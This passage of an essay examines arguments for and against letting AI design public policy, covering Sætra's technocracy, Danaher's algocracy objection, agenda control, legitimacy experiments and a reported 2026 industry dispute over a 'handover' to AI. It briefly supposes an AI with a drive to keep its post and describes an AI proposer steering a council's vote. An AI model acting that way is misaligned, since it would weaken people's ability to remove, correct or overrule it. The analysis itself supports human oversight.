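1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should put into force the policies that do best by those values.
3. In some areas, AI can choose such policies better than people can.
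4. So AI should choose policies in those areas.

Sætra uses the AI Economist as an example of where the technology might lead, and asks readers to imagine a mature version that works on a large scale. He then considers five objections. People may need political activity in order to thrive. Decisions may lack legitimacy if people take no part in them. Machines are not moral beings, so perhaps they should not decide matters that affect people's lives. Nobody may be able to follow the machine's reasoning, and nobody may be accountable for the result. He concludes that none of these defeats the proposal, provided there are controls and backups and people keep setting society's direction and fundamental goals.

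The third premise is an assumption about future systems, and the AI Economist gives it little support, since its tax schedule did about as well as an existing formula when people played under it. Even if the premise were true, good judgement alone wouldn't give AI a right to rule. A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. The argument needs something more to establish that right, and in Sætra's version it is that people choose the goals while AI only finds the means.

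That division is hard to maintain. Suppose a parliament adopts equality times productivity as its goal, and two tax schedules both leave four workers with 180, 210, 240 and 270 coins, but one gives the 270 to the most skilled worker and the other gives it to the least skilled. Both schedules score the same, so the parliament's goal doesn't determine which worker ends up richest, and the system makes a political choice when it picks a schedule. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, which is why he calls the arrangement a technocracy.

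He has since sounded more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that societies always mix technocracy with democracy but should be wary of trying to "go all out". According to a University of Oslo page on his work, people who value democracy may need new and stronger arguments for it, and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

### Danaher's objection to algocracy

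Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He doesn't mean that machines have seized power, and he intends the word to be neutral. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
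3. So reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

He models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by the wise. Estlund holds that even if some citizens know better than others which policies are good, a procedure must be justifiable in terms that the people under it can understand.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each arriving item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less space than grouping similar products, and everyone understands the purpose. But no worker can find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that governments will adopt systems that are easy to understand at first but later become too complex for anyone to understand.

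He thinks people need to know more than a system's purpose. Someone selected for a tax audit, for example, should be able to examine and criticise the factors behind the selection, though not every line of code. He gives three reasons why this is difficult: companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers can't explain, and new algorithms run on top of many older ones.

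His second premise is weaker for AI designers than for the data-mining systems he had in mind. A neural network can help researchers find a rule that is easy to read, such as the one-line formula for the common pool. Players could understand that formula without understanding the search that led to it. They had no part in choosing it, though, so publishing a readable rule meets the demand for understanding but not the demand for participation.

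One can also doubt that a rule is legitimate only if people can understand it. Few people understand the tax law that their own parliament wrote, but they can hire an accountant, read the debates and challenge an assessment in court. On this view, opacity is harmful because it blocks these remedies, and a rule that is hard to understand can still be legitimate if people have other effective ways to contest it.

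Danaher concedes that algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and that they may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although programmers can also build their own biases into them. He therefore doubts that governments should simply resist such systems. He concludes that algocracy threatens legitimacy, which leaves open whether better results could sometimes outweigh a loss of legitimacy.

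### Rule by people whom voters can remove

A third argument is about power more than understanding. According to this argument, voters must be able to remove the people who make binding rules, and because they cannot remove an AI designer, its rules are legitimate only if removable officials adopt them as their own.

Judges and central bankers are a difficulty for the democratic view, since in many countries voters can't remove them either. Defenders of the view usually reply that an elected legislature gave these officials their powers and can change those powers. But a legislature could give powers to an AI designer in the same way, so with this reply the democratic view allows more delegation than it first seems to.

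Voters could also elect the designer directly, as the simulated workers in *LLM Economist* did. Elections let voters choose between candidates, and they also give politicians who want to keep their posts a reason to serve the public. That incentive is missing if a network has no drive to keep its post, but a network with a strong drive to keep it would be a more serious problem.

### When AI proposes and elected people decide

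Koster and colleagues offer a compromise in the Democratic AI paper, presenting their method as a way to develop policies that elected people would then put into force. They say their results do not support "AI government", and they cite Sætra's article as an example of the idea they reject. Both sides distinguish technical from political work, but Sætra would let AI settle the policy once people have set the goals, while Koster and colleagues would leave the final decision to elected representatives.

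The compromise depends on those representatives being able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose an AI system sends a legislature 100 proposals, of which 10 would do harm. A competent legislature might reject 8 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 good ones. It then adopts 83 proposals, 2 of them harmful. A legislature that can't tell the difference and rejects a tenth of everything adopts 90 proposals, 9 of them harmful, so the harmful share stays at 10 per cent despite its veto. Such a legislature could still judge a proposal by its effects if it can try the rule on a small scale and the harm shows up quickly.

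Representatives who understand everything can still lose control if the AI chooses what they vote on, especially when the existing rule is far from what they want. Suppose a bridge toll is £1, and a majority of the council wants it to be as close to £3 as possible. A system trained to maximise revenue proposes £4.90, and the council may only accept or reject it. The council accepts, because £4.90 is £1.90 away from £3 and £1 is £2 away. If the existing toll were £2.50, the council would reject anything above £3.50.

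Political scientists call this agenda control. A council that can amend the proposal can set the toll at £3, so the compromise needs a right to amend, or at least several competing proposals. Even with a right to amend, the proposer keeps some influence, as ChatGPT's suggestions in Kingsland showed.

Rules that update continuously cause a different difficulty. If a system changes the toll every day and the council meets once a month, the council can approve the method of updating but not each toll. The council could limit the size of each change, but small changes add up. A cap of 2 per cent a week allows the toll to almost triple in a year, because 1.02 to the power of 52 is about 2.8. A fixed range, such as £2 to £6, is safer. The elected council then decides the range and the AI decides the toll within it, which is closer to Sætra's technocracy than to the arrangement Koster and colleagues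 describe.

### How the source of a rule affects behaviour

Researchers can measure acceptance. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman did so in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from producer cooperatives. In the game they played, each farmer decided how much to give to a common fund, and in some groups a monitor could punish players. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lottery, but all monitors had the same powers. Punishment by a monitor increased cooperation, and farmers responded more to elected monitors than to those chosen by lottery.

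The experiment suggests that the same power works better when people elect the monitor who holds it than when a lottery picks the monitor. But an election may select a different sort of person than a lottery does, so this conclusion depends on ruling out that elected monitors simply did the job better. The experiment involved no AI, but an AI designer that nobody chose is more like the monitor picked by lottery than the elected one.

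In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to assess decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by the two together. Respondents tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those by politicians alone on process and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. This is encouraging for the propose-and-decide compromise, although survey ratings can't show whether people would obey.

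In a newer set of behavioral experiments, Naito and Shirado (2026, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*) offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if a system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The contents were already fixed when she chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking box B alone.

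The table shows how many people still gave up the guaranteed dollar. The comparison group faced a random draw in the first two studies and no prediction in the third. The third study replaced the boxes with similar choices in everyday stories, such as a job interview.

| Study | Comparison group | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
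| 2 (601 people), no prior interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| 2, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3 (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, an AI prediction multiplied by 3.39 the odds that people would give up the dollar by taking only box B. The cost depends on what the system predicts. If it always predicts both boxes, these people get nothing instead of $1, and average earnings fall by 42.9 per cent. If it always predicts one box, they get $3 instead of $4, and average earnings fall by 10.7 per cent.

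No AI made any predictions in these experiments, so the label alone changed people's behaviour. The human expert had a somewhat larger effect than the AI (an odds ratio of 1.67), and some participants described experts as a more acceptable source of predictions. In a fourth study, the system predicted "both boxes" five rounds in a row. By the last round, 30.6 per cent of people still took only box B, twice the share who did so under a random draw in the second study.

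Naito and Shirado tested predictions, and nobody in their experiments had to accept a rule. If their result extends to rules, an AI's reputation might make people follow its rules more readily, but deferring to a system for no good reason does not show that people have reason to accept its rules.

In mechanism design, the source of a rule can affect how well it works. Suppose four players with 10 coins each contribute to a shared fund that is multiplied by 1.6. When they don't know who wrote the rules, they give 8 coins each under an AI's rule and 7.5 under a human's, so they end with averages of 14.8 and 14.5 coins. If learning that an AI wrote the first rule cuts contributions to 7, average income under it falls to 14.2, below the 14.5 under the human's rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may respond very differently to automated systems than to mechanisms designed by people.

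The main Democratic AI votes can't show such an effect, because players knew the rule-setters only by letters. A direct test would give every group the same rule and tell some that an AI had designed it, some that a person had, and some nothing. To avoid lying, the researchers could use a rule that a person and an AI had each arrived at independently. Other groups would be told that an AI had proposed the rule and would vote on whether to adopt it. If groups that adopted the rule contributed more than those that were simply given it, the vote would be improving results as well as satisfying a principle.

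### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about delegating decisions to AI on a far larger scale. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. As Mills describes their reasoning, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. This argument also appeals to better results, but it omits Sætra's condition that people set the goals.

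The report also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". In a 2024 essay, he describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Such systems would be designing a mechanism for everyone. But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

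Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy on tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases", but he also accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about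 human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

The two sides' stated positions are close. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), points out that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the post consistent with Amodei's public record and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover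 from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

Others doubt that anyone has chosen a handover. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, argues that many people in the industry expect AI to take over running institutions. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, quotes him as saying that they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". He urges people to reject that view, and notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that he speaks for himself. Mowshowitz thinks that rejecting it is easier than finding an alternative, since no AI company has a better plan and every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that most of humanity has no obvious opportunity to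 consent to a handover, and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also useful for AI systems that design rules. A self-driving car operates under traffic law, whereas a system that sets taxes is making law, so by his standard it would be governing. A system that searches for tax schedules and presents them to a parliament is completing a task, but only if the parliament really chooses. If its members can't judge the schedules, or are allowed to vote on only one, the system is governing, though no one decided that it should.

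### Conditions for delegating

Delegation is easier to justify when people can limit it and take it back. A law can limit its scope by listing what a system may set and within what range, such as the toll on one bridge between £2 and £6, and leaving everything else to the legislature. But permissions that each look harmless may together cover most of what a government does. Sætra calls this "AI creep" and wants societies to debate the uses of AI in government before it happens.

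A government that delegates a decision to an AI system can reverse that choice only if it has a working alternative and staff who know how to run it, as well as the legal right to switch the system off. Amazon could abandon its storage algorithm tomorrow, but its workers would then be unable to find anything on the shelves. A government should therefore occasionally return to the old method for a few days to check that it still works. Even then, some effects can't be undone. For example, a shop that closed because of a badly chosen toll won't reopen when the toll changes.

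People also need a way to contest both the rule and how officials apply it to them. They need reasons they can argue with, meaning reasons that refer to standards the legislature has set. Whoever hears a complaint must have the power to change the outcome. If 10,000 people complain and none succeeds, either the rule is almost perfect or complaints have no real chance of succeeding.

A rule with an expiry date ends unless enough legislators vote to renew it, whereas a bad rule without one stays in force until enough of them vote to repeal it. The effect of an expiry date depends heavily on what replaces the expired rule. If the bridge toll drops to zero, a council that wants £3 will accept any proposal below £6 to avoid losing the revenue. If the toll reverts to an earlier £2.50, the council can again refuse anything above £3.50.

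People must keep the power to repeal the rules, and must be able to use it without permission from the AI system or the company that runs it. They also need independent advice about what repeal would do, because otherwise they would have to rely on the system they want to remove for that information. A parliament can repeal a published tax table by a vote, because officials then stop using the table. If an AI system also collects the tax, pays the benefits and maintains its own software, the vote has an effect only if officials can make the system stop.
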